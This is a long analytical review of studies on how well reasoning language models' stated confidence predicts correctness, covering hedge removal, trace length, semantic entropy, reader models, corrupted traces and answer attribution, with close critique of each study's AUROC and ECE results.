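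Removing the hedging words made confidence too high but raised AUROC on both datasets. On TriviaQA, the model gave nearly every answer either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right while those at 65% were generally wrong. Yoon and colleagues think that using only two levels gave the model an advantage in AUROC, but that can't be the whole explanation. Merging two levels turns every pair of answers between them into a tie, which counts as half, so it raises AUROC only if the finer levels had ranked those pairs worse than chance. It seems more likely that the hedging words had lowered confidence overall, including on some correct answers, and so made the ranking less accurate.

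Counting hedges could not separate right from wrong answers in a text without any, so R1-Distill must have been using something else, such as the facts and rejected candidates in the trace or its own recognition of the answer. It also didn't need its original wording, since GPT-4.1 had edited the text. The editing is a possible source of error, though. The researchers inspected 100 of the traces with hedges removed, and nine failed their check because hedging remained or other content had changed. GPT-4.1 may also be able to answer some of the questions, and if it left more doubt in traces that conflicted with its own answers, R1-Distill's AUROC would rise for reasons unrelated to R1-Distill.

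### Borrowed reasoning and forced length

Reasoning models' better confidence might come from their extra training rather than from the text that training leads them to write. To test this, Yoon and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models three of R1-Distill's traces to imitate, taken from TriviaQA questions outside the test set. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, as good as GLM-Z1's. Qwen2.5-Instruct and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct improved less, but they improved on every measure and on both recall datasets.

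The baseline makes these results look somewhat better than they are. For the baseline, the models answered in one turn and stated their confidence in the next, and GLM-4 did worse that way than in the main experiment, where its ECE was 0.084. Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA was 0.696 with the borrowed examples, below the 0.720 it reached without them in the main experiment. The published abstract describes the test as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source" of the gains, where slow thinking means exploring alternatives, checking and backtracking. To show this, the researchers would have needed a control with three examples of straightforward reasoning, because any worked examples might have changed how the models used the confidence scale.

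Still, the weights of these models did not change, so a model can get much of the benefit without the training that produces reasoning models. This is evidence against the idea that such training has to add a special ability to self-assess. The result is still consistent with the internal-signal account, because GLM-4 might evaluate a reflective trace using signals that other readers of the trace lack.

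When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished traces to make reasoning models continue, calibration did not reliably improve. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity. In all these experiments, the content of the trace affected the confidence, but the same model did the reasoning and stated the confidence. Nobody tested whether another reader of the trace would have been as well calibrated.

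### Reasoning that inflates confidence

Other researchers have found that reasoning makes models overconfident. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, on more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after at least three steps of reasoning, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to the letter it chose.

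Reasoning raised this probability for all seven models, and raised it more on wrong answers than on right ones. ECE got worse for five of them. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.11 to 0.28, while for GPT-4o it improved slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11. Fu and colleagues also looked only at questions where a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so that accuracy was identical. On these questions, reasoning made ECE worse for every model, including GPT-4o (0.07 to 0.09).

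This is token probability, which behaves differently from stated confidence after a trace. A model's overall probability of giving answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the traces $r$ it might write:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

Suppose that six out of ten traces for a question conclude "b" and the other four "c", and that each trace makes its own conclusion 99% probable. Averaged over traces, "b" has a probability of about 60%. But a researcher who samples only one trace per question will see a probability of 99% for whichever letter that trace concluded. If "b" is correct, the model is wrong in four runs out of ten, with the same 99% confidence as when it is right. The final answer's probability doesn't reflect the uncertainty about which trace the model would produce, because it is computed after the trace is written.

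When a model considers both "b" and "c" in a single trace, the text contains some of that uncertainty, and the model can use it when stating its confidence. This may be why alternatives mattered so much to R1-Distill's calibration. The three-step answers in the MMLU experiment probably contained few alternatives, although Fu and colleagues did not measure this.

They also describe a case in which the argument cannot have raised the probability. The question was which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. The model wrote that bradycardia is a symptom but still chose it, the correct answer, with a probability about 10 points higher than when it answered directly. In another example, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, while correct reasoning typically led to probabilities above 99%. The last few percentage points may therefore still contain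 some information about correctness, but these are single cases.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, reach a harsher conclusion about newer models, finding that their confidence scores barely predicted correctness. They challenged correct answers from nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?", and tested whether confidence scores could help the models keep those answers. The scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with correctness and an AUROC of 0.57. They clustered around 93–95%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that writing a long justification itself makes a model highly confident.

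Their measure, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the phrase "The correct answer: X", explains part of the clustering. Four of the phrase's five elements are the same every time. If those four are practically certain and the model gives X a probability of 70%, the score is $0.7^{1/5}$, or 93%. Even at 50%, the score would be 87%. The formula squeezes the scores together without changing their order, so it doesn't account for the low AUROC.

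The sample may account for some of that. The part of the analysis that sorts correct answers by confidence covers 579 answers, almost exactly the number of questions GPT-5.1 got right at the start (578). Li and colleagues also ran their other comparisons of confidence measures on GPT-5.1, so the result may describe only that model. If the correlation comes from the same answers, there were very few errors to predict, because GPT-5.1 stayed correct in about 99% of the follow-up rounds. Li and colleagues didn't ask the models to state their confidence or test them without reasoning, so the experiment can't show that the trace caused the high scores.

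### Deeper reasoning

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models released between December 2024 and February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on five datasets. Their stated confidence was typically above 85, even for wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its makers selected because GPT-4 had got them wrong, every model was less than 40% accurate.

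Across the datasets, ECE had a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The correlation was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four models. A model that wrote "95%" after every answer would also produce a correlation of −1, because its ECE would be 0.95 minus its accuracy. So Gemini's average confidence can hardly have changed with the difficulty of the dataset. A habit of stating about the same confidence on every dataset would explain that pattern better than self-monitoring or careful reading of the trace, though the model may still have varied its confidence between questions within a dataset.

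Mei and colleagues then tested Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings. They say in their abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but on average across the datasets it improved both accuracy and ECE. The effect on ECE depended on how much the extra reasoning improved accuracy. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from the low to the high setting and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

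The clearest evidence of inflated confidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at all three settings. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. If confidence rose similarly on questions the model got right at every setting, the ranking of answers by confidence would not change, but Mei and colleagues don't report that comparison.

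### A model as critic of its own trace

The same researchers also tested whether a model could improve its confidence by reviewing its trace. In a new session, they gave the model the question and its earlier reasoning and answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A neutral prompt only asked the model to think about the trace. Two stricter prompts asked it to find flaws, and one of these also withheld the original confidence. For models whose internal reasoning is hidden, the trace was an explanation included in their response.

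On average across Claude, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse and the stricter prompts improved it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini gained most on SimpleQA. For example, one model was asked when Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra, and it answered 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. On review, the model wrote that the reasoning relied on guesses from the artists' biographies and cut its confidence to 20%.

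Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, became more confident after review, with nearly twice as many of its confidence figures falling between 90% and 95%. On one chemistry question, both Claude and o3-mini chose a wrong option. The stricter prompts lowered o3-mini's confidence from 95% to 75% or 80%, but Claude's rose from 90% to 95% under all three prompts, and it described the argument as chemically sound.

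This is half of the comparison needed to separate the trace-reading account from the internal-signal account. The other half would give DeepSeek R1's traces to o3-mini and o3-mini's traces to DeepSeek R1. The gains also need a check for discrimination, meaning whether confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An instruction to find flaws may lower confidence in every answer, and that alone would reduce ECE for an overconfident model. The prompt that withheld the original confidence slightly worsened ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate, which is consistent with a general reduction in confidence.

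### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask for confidence. Mei's team asked for bare numbers. When Yoon and colleagues tested that format, R1-Distill's calibration worsened and it lost most of its ECE advantage over Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.184 against 0.195 on TriviaQA). GLM-Z1 was now worse than GLM-4 on NonambigQA (0.306 against 0.217). The reasoning models kept an advantage in AUROC, however, with R1-Distill scoring 0.806 against 0.735 on TriviaQA. Their confidence was still informative, but the numbers were too high. Good calibration therefore depends partly on the list of confidence classes in the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the model simply reports an internal probability.

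Calibration also depends on the questions. R1-Distill's ECE was far higher on NonambigQA, where it got only half the answers right, than on TriviaQA. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.178 on one set of factual questions and 0.542 on others, before any training to improve its confidence. These results are consistent with the comparison with instruction-tuned models, since a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart and still be badly overconfident on hard questions. Mei's team did not include instruction-tuned counterparts in their experiment.

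Model size may also matter. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning and training on reasoning traces both improved stated calibration on reasoning tasks. But on factual benchmarks their reasoning models replied "I don't know" significantly less often, a drawback they attribute to small models in particular. Stating a sensible confidence and declining to answer are different behaviours, so training could improve stated confidence while making models less likely to decline when they should.

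Zeng and colleagues also report higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning, while Claude and o3-mini became more confident in their persistent errors when they reasoned for longer. These findings are compatible because a trace can be long either because the question is hard or because the model is set to reason more. At a higher reasoning setting, the extra text may mostly add support for an answer the model has already chosen.

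## How much of the confidence can be read from the trace

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested the trace-reading account by having a second model read the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model whose traces Yoon and colleagues cut and edited. They asked whether the model holds a hidden belief about its answer that it can report directly, or whether it has no reliable belief to report and its confidence becomes trustworthy only after it has explored possible answers in writing.

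### Confidence with and without reasoning

Podolak and Verma used 270 questions without answer options. Of these, 125 came from two mathematics sets (GSM8K and the AIME 2024 competition) and 145 from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU, which mostly test recall. They controlled how long the model reasoned with a program that ended the trace at a set number of tokens and added "Wait," if the model would have stopped sooner. The model then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

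Without reasoning, the model answered 41% of the questions correctly, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With 100–500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose to 63% and AUROC to 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% on correct answers but fell to about 80% on errors.

In mathematics, these figures describe two different sets of answers, because the reasoning corrected many of them. The factual questions give a cleaner comparison. With about 220 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on them rose only from 51% to 53%, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Much of the benefit therefore came early, which may be why Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding "Wait," to completed traces.

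### Semantic entropy at the same cost

Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers to one question are spread. The researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose the question is which town has the Fitzwilliam Museum. If eight of ten answers name Cambridge, in whatever words, and two name Oxford, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Podolak and Verma sampled ten short answers per question without any reasoning, and had GPT-4o-mini group them. The most common answer counted as the model's answer.

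Ten short answers take about as many tokens as a 220-token trace, so the two methods can be compared fairly. The table gives each method's AUROC, with accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 (39%) | 0.72 (55%) | 0.88 (37%) |
| Factual | 0.66 (51%) | 0.84 (53%) | 0.89 (47%) |
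| Mathematical | 0.59 (27%) | 0.73 (56%) | 0.86 (25%) |

On factual questions, stated confidence after reasoning performed almost as well as semantic entropy. Podolak and Verma conclude that both methods work because they explore the range of answers the model might give. The mathematical results fit this explanation less well, since semantic entropy performed clearly better there. But the two methods were also applied to different answers. A model that has to guess the result of a long calculation will probably guess differently each time, which makes its errors easy to detect with semantic entropy.

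A trace is also not a set of independent samples. Podolak and Verma print a trace about the Fitzwilliam Museum in which the model mentions Oxford only to reject it, because it associates Oxford with the Ashmolean. Oxford's appearance in the trace does not imply the model would have answered "Oxford" in some share of runs.

Semantic entropy fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues with fifteen samples per question. When all fifteen samples agreed on a wrong answer, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.46, compared with 0.88 for errors on which the samples disagreed. Althoubi also found that reasoning makes repeated mistakes more likely. When Qwen3-8B gave two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem, they matched 38% of the time with reasoning off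 and 51% with it on. Repeated mistakes would be a good test of Podolak and Verma's view, because if stated confidence only summarised the alternatives a model explores, it should stay high on these errors.

### The reader test

Podolak and Verma then gave the traces to GPT-4o-mini. It listed the candidate answers in each trace, then predicted which one the first model would choose when the candidates were presented as lettered options. They measured GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities over the letters, rather than asking it how confident the first model was.

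At 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.851 for the model's own confidence and 0.841 for the reader's score. The rank correlation between the two measures had a magnitude of 0.57. This magnitude was low when the reader had no reasoning to read, and it rose with trace length. Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all of the confidence signal is accessible in the trace, and that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty.

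The reader detected errors about as well as the author. With 270 questions, the standard error of an AUROC this high is about 0.02, so a gap of 0.01 is within sampling error. But two raters can have equal AUROCs and still rank the same answers differently. Take two right answers, R1 and R2, and two wrong ones, W1 and W2. Suppose the author ranks them R1, W1, R2, W2, from most to least confident, and the reader ranks them R2, W2, R1, W1. Each rater places the right answer higher in three of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. Yet the correlation between their rankings is −0.6, and averaging the two rankings puts both right answers ahead of both wrong ones. In this example, each rater has information that the other lacks.

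A correlation of 0.57 means that the two rankings share about a third of their variance (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The rest may reflect information that only the model that wrote the trace has, or it may be noise. Models tend to state confidence in a few round numbers, and the resulting ties limit how closely any finer score can match. The two scores also measure different things. If a trace ends with the model saying that it can't remember and will guess 1961, the answer is easy to predict, but the confidence should be low. To find out whether the model's own confidence adds anything, Podolak and Verma would have had to combine it with the reader's score and check whether the pair did better than two outside readers.

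The reader's score may also reflect GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of the subject as well as its reading of the trace. The prompt for listing candidate answers told GPT-4o-mini to include the correct one, even if the trace never mentioned it. This could lengthen the list when the first model was wrong, but not when its own answer was already the correct one, and a longer list can raise the entropy. GPT-4o-mini also made the list from the full trace, even for tests in which it then saw only the beginning, so its scores on short traces benefited somewhat from later text.

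Another difficulty is that the system prompt told the first model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. In the museum trace, the model writes that it is "pretty confident" and later that its confidence is high, so a reader can copy that verdict. The confidence would then be readable from the trace, but this wouldn't show how the model reached it, and the model might have used a signal of its own.

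Podolak and Verma could have separated most of these possibilities by testing more readers. Showing a reader only the question would measure how much of the 0.841 came from recognising hard questions. Showing it the question and the final answer would measure how much came from knowing the subject. They could also have removed the explicit statements of confidence before showing the trace to GPT-4o-mini. Finally, they could have repeated the procedure with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the reader, in a fresh session, to see whether the model that wrote the trace does better than a different model.

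### Missing confidence or unstated confidence

Podolak and Verma think the improvement from an AUROC of 0.56 suggests that the model had no latent information about its uncertainty before it reasoned. But a score near chance only shows that the model did not state such information, and their own results suggest that it existed. Semantic entropy reached 0.88 using short answers that the same model wrote without reasoning, so the spread of its possible answers already depended on whether it knew the right one. The network computes the probabilities behind that spread every time it answers, at least for the first words. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which researchers trained probes to approximate semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. Podolak and Verma themselves refer in closing to "the uncertainty already latent in these models".

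The pooled AUROC of 0.56 also understates how well the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Without reasoning, its AUROC was 0.66 on factual questions and 0.59 on mathematical ones. A pooled AUROC can fall below both only if confidence is worse at comparing answers across the two kinds of question than within a kind. The model's confidence was therefore close to useless for comparing a factual answer with a mathematical one, but it contained some information about which factual answers were right.

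The experiment supports a narrower claim, that this model states its confidence much better after reasoning than before. One explanation is that the model creates the information behind its confidence by writing out alternatives in the trace. Another is that the model already had a signal of its confidence, and writing the trace helped turn it into a percentage.

### Counting tokens

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tried a much simpler method than having GPT-4o-mini interpret the trace. They counted its tokens and treated a shorter trace as a more confident one. They tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, along with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The models also stated their confidence, either in the phrases that Yoon and colleagues used or as a number from 0 to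 100. The table shows the average AUROC across the datasets. The columns marked "both" use the sum of confidence and length after putting them on a common scale.

| Model | Phrases: confidence | Phrases: length | Phrases: both | Numbers: confidence | Numbers: length | Numbers: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.673 | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 0.710 | 0.756 | 0.771 | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
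| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.661 | 0.679 | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

When the reasoning models stated their confidence in phrases, the token count separated right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence did. When they used numbers, stated confidence was clearly better for two of the four models. The token count, which *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* calls "free but unscaled", only ranks answers, so it cannot replace a stated percentage.

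Adding trace length to stated confidence gave the best result in 110 of 120 combinations of reasoning model, dataset and prompt. Stated confidence must therefore reflect something besides length, though that could be any other feature of the text. The gain also means that the models did not use all the information in their traces. Length is the closest equivalent to Koriat's cue of how easily an answer comes to mind, and these models seem to use it only partly.

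Counting certain words works about as well as counting all the tokens. Devic and colleagues looked at "forking" tokens, points where the network spreads its probability widely over possible next tokens. Many are words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". A count of six words (maybe, perhaps, possibly, considering, however, or) did better than stated confidence for all four reasoning models when they stated it in phrases, but worse for three of the four when they stated it in numbers. The researchers chose the six words after seeing which tokens predicted errors best, so the counts may do slightly worse on new questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ranked its own answers better after GPT-4.1 removed the hedges from its traces, so the model doesn't necessarily need a cue that helps an outside reader.

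The words of a trace do not show the probability the model assigned to each token. For OpenThinker2-32B, the probability of the whole output had an average AUROC of 0.744, barely higher than the 0.728 for length in the same test. This probability falls with every token the model adds, so it partly measures length too. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead trains a small network to predict whether the final answer is right from the sequence of individual token confidence values, without the question or the text.

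### Why longer traces contain more errors

Devic and colleagues argue that reasoning training creates the link between trace length and errors. iw-SFT and OpenThinker2 are versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces, with about 1,000 questions for iw-SFT and more than 100,000 traces for OpenThinker2. With the phrase prompt, the AUROC of length on TriviaQA was 0.608 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 0.845 for iw-SFT and 0.851 for OpenThinker2.

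The link between length and correctness might be a side effect of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. GRPO divides the training signal for each response by the response's length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. This could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the link can arise without that division. But both gains were small, and the larger gains in the 32B models might still come partly from GRPO, because all of those models learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with GRPO. In the same 7B experiment, stated confidence became less informative, as its AUROC fell from 0.618 to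 0.559 with GRPO and to 0.569 with the variant.

Althoubi disputes that reasoning training makes length predictive of correctness. On open-ended mathematics, length predicted correctness about as well with Qwen3's reasoning off as with it on, and the highest AUROC for length in the study came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the difference from Devic's results to answer format, since many of Devic's datasets were multiple-choice. The Qwen3 comparison is weak evidence about training, because the same trained weights produced both sets of answers. Answer format can't be the whole explanation, because NonambigQA asks for free answers, and the AUROC of length there with the phrase prompt was 0.513 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and between 0.678 and 0.745 for the reasoning models.

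A more likely explanation is that length becomes informative whenever a model writes out its working or its alternatives. Ordinary models do this for mathematics but rarely for trivia. When Devic and colleagues asked models for five guesses before the final answer, the AUROC of length on TriviaQA reached 0.759 even for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Difficulty could also explain the link between longer traces and errors, since hard questions need longer traces and produce more errors. Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2-32B on 10,000 mathematics problems that a language model had sorted by difficulty. Within each level, both trace length and stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than chance. The assigned levels therefore don't fully explain the link, but problems in the same level can still differ in difficulty, and a language model's difficulty rating isn't the same as how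 often models fail.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) applies a stricter test by comparing several traces for the same question. On questions that a model sometimes got right, accuracy was highest when the trace was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and lower when it was much shorter or much longer. Length made little difference on easy questions, and almost none on the hardest. Some of the link between length and accuracy therefore remains when the question is the same, but shorter traces aren't always more accurate. Most studies of uncertainty don't separate length from other signals in this way. Braun and colleagues warn that many uncertainty scores implicitly rely on length, and they report their own results with and without controlling for it.

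### The same trace in a different context

Irrelevant text in the prompt can change both the length of the trace and the stated confidence. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B's average trace shrank from 28,771 to 16,415 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Four other models also wrote shorter traces and became less accurate. If shorter traces were treated as a sign of higher confidence, the less accurate answers would have been rated more reliable.

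On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner with the added text. Most of the reduction came after that point, where the model normally checks its work.

Rodionov and colleagues then held the trace constant and changed only the text before the problem. They removed the last 64 tokens of each trace, inserted a sentence in which the model begins to estimate its confidence, and had Qwen3-32B choose one of ten confidence classes. The table shows how often the model chose the highest class, "Almost certain".

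| | Confidence asked without added text | Confidence asked after 16,000 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trace written without added text | 62.0% | 90.4% |
| Trace written after added text | 41.2% | 85.4% |

The trace did affect confidence, since without added text the model was less confident in the shorter, less thoroughly checked traces. But the added Shakespeare had a larger effect and nearly erased the difference between the two kinds of trace. When the model gave a number from 0 to 99 instead of a class, the effect on the normal traces was much smaller, with the share of top scores rising from 85.9% to 90.4%. Because the model mostly chose between the two highest classes or the two highest numbers, the table may make a modest change in confidence look dramatic. Rodionov and colleagues did not measure calibration, so the higher confidence isn't necessarily less accurate.

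The shift in confidence is hard to reconcile with a strict trace-reading account, in which confidence depends only on the question, the trace and the answer. But it isn't evidence of privileged self-knowledge either, because the plays contain no information about whether a proof is sound. The model also became more likely to stop reasoning. When it continued the cut traces, 46% of them ended within 64 tokens with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, compared with 21% without the added text. Perhaps a long prompt makes the model treat its work as finished, which raises its stated confidence. Another model with the same plays in its prompt might become overconfident in the same way. Rodionov and colleagues could test this by having one model rate another's traces with and without the plays.

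## Whether confidence follows the strength of the reasoning

A model's confidence could follow whether the answer is right, whether the written steps support it, or whether the text sounds assured, and these often go together. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by writing that the 6 on top clearly cancels the 6 below, leaving 1/4. The answer is right and the wording is assured, but the step is invalid, because the same rule would wrongly turn 13/34 into 1/4. Confidence would be high here if it followed correctness or tone, but low if it followed the validity of the steps. If the model had instead written "maybe the 6s cancel", confidence that followed tone would drop, even though the step and the answer would be the same.

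Calibration scores compare a model's confidence only with whether its answer is right. If a trace reaches the right answer through an invalid cancellation, a model that detects the mistake and states 20% confidence gets a Brier penalty of 0.64, while one that misses it and states 95% gets 0.0025. Checking the steps therefore improves calibration only when bad steps lead to wrong answers, and often they don't. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used o3-mini to look for flaws in traces by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, o3-mini flagged at least one flaw in 67.2% of the traces with right answers and found none in 18.7% of those with wrong answers. A model that gave high confidence to the unflagged traces and low confidence to the rest would have an AUROC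 of only 0.57.

Some of the flags are doubtful, though. In one commonsense question from Gai and colleagues, the model had to say what ideas a man called James might not like. It wrote that James would probably favour "control model", then chose "manual". Gai and colleagues count this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but it fits, because the question is about what James would dislike.

### Corrupted traces

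Researchers can test whether confidence depends on the reasoning steps by corrupting the steps and leaving the answer unchanged. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) that they had trained to end each response with a short self-assessment and a confidence score from 0 to 10. They replaced words and numbers in the finished trace with random tokens, kept the final answer, and had the model give its score again. The table shows the 8B model's average scores before and after the corruption.

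| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.44 → 9.03 | 6.44 → 5.77 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.85 → 7.34 | 6.22 → 5.54 |
| MATH-500 | 9.81 → 9.57 | 8.44 → 7.62 |
| GSM8K | 9.86 → 9.76 | 8.57 → 8.06 |

Average confidence fell for every model on all four datasets. When right and wrong answers are considered separately, the only increase was a slight one for the 4B model's right answers on AIME. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models actively evaluate whether their reasoning is coherent and how well it supports the answer.

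Most of the drops in confidence are small, however. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 8B model still gave its right answers a confidence of 9.76 out of 10. A score that measured whether the steps support the answer should have dropped much further, unless the corruption was light (the description of the test doesn't give the share of words replaced). In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, wrong answers lost more confidence than right ones, so the gap in average confidence grew. Much of what separated right from wrong answers must therefore have survived the corruption. It could have been the difficulty of the question, the answer itself, or the length of the trace, which swapping individual words should change little.

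Sun and colleagues corrupted traces only for models that had gone through their training, so the experiment can't show whether that training created the sensitivity. Their comparison models, trained on plain reasoning, gave a confidence score on only 5–6% of AIME problems. But the 4B and 8B versions gave one on more than 90% of GSM8K problems, so they could have run the same test there.

The test also doesn't control for the effect of garbled text. Random tokens make a passage garbled as well as illogical, and a model might lower its confidence after any garbled text. An experiment could separate the two effects by garbling the connecting words in some traces while leaving every calculation intact, and changing a single number in others so that the argument fails but still reads smoothly. If confidence follows the strength of the reasoning, the changed number should lower it more than the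 garbling does. Confidence can respond to edits that keep the text fluent, as it did when GPT-4.1 removed the backtracking from R1-Distill's traces, but that edit was not meant to make the argument invalid.

The training data could also explain the falls in confidence. Qwen3-8B wrote the example self-assessments with instructions to lower its score for gaps, contradictions and repeated use of "Wait". A model that imitates these examples will mark down a messy trace whether or not it checks the argument. Reinforcement learning then rewarded high scores for right answers and low scores for wrong ones, with no separate reward for judging the steps correctly.

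### The same answer from the model or the user

Confidence can also change when the answer and the evidence for it stay the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU with an answer already filled in. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer appeared in the model's turn.

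| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The average combines very different results from the open models, which came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For stated percentages, the gap was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the gap may also come from the wording of the prompt, which changed slightly along with the attribution. The request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

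The researchers inserted each of the four options one at a time, so three out of four answers were wrong. The chat format labels each turn as the model's or the user's, and these models responded to the label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model is confident in an answer in its own turn because it would otherwise have given a different one. This inference would often be sensible in normal use, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model, but it fails here because the models did not choose the answers.

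Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence, which improved calibration in their tests. Part of the improvement on MMLU follows from the experiment's design. Exactly a quarter of the inserted answers were right, and average confidence was above 25% in both versions, so a general drop in confidence could reduce ECE by itself. But average calibration also improved on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU, so the benefit isn't limited to inserted multiple-choice options.

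### Missing and conflicting evidence

Researchers can also vary how strongly the question itself supports an answer. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) generated 45 descriptions of fictional patients and had gpt-4.1-nano choose between two causes of cognitive decline, an Alzheimer-type disorder and depression. The descriptions differed in how strongly the symptoms favoured one diagnosis and in whether the information was clear, incomplete or conflicting. Nazzal tested each description with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials.

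In a regression that controlled for the strength of the evidence and the prompt, missing information lowered the model's confidence by 4.8 points. Conflicting information lowered it by only 0.08 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.94). Nazzal concludes that the model responded appropriately to missing information but not to conflicting information.

The published averages suggest a milder conclusion. The model's mean confidence was 81.1% on clear descriptions, 76.6% on conflicting ones and 71.4% on incomplete ones. Confidence did fall by about 4.5 points when the evidence conflicted. But a symptom of depression also weakens the overall case for Alzheimer's, and in the regression this accounts for nearly all of the drop, leaving almost none for the conflict itself.

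That is reasonable if each symptom counts independently and the model weighs them all correctly, because then only the balance matters. But gpt-4.1-nano did not always weigh them correctly. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting symptoms, it chose the right diagnosis in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. These trials account for five of the model's seven errors in the whole experiment, but they used only three descriptions, each with three prompts, so the result may reflect one or two unusual cases.

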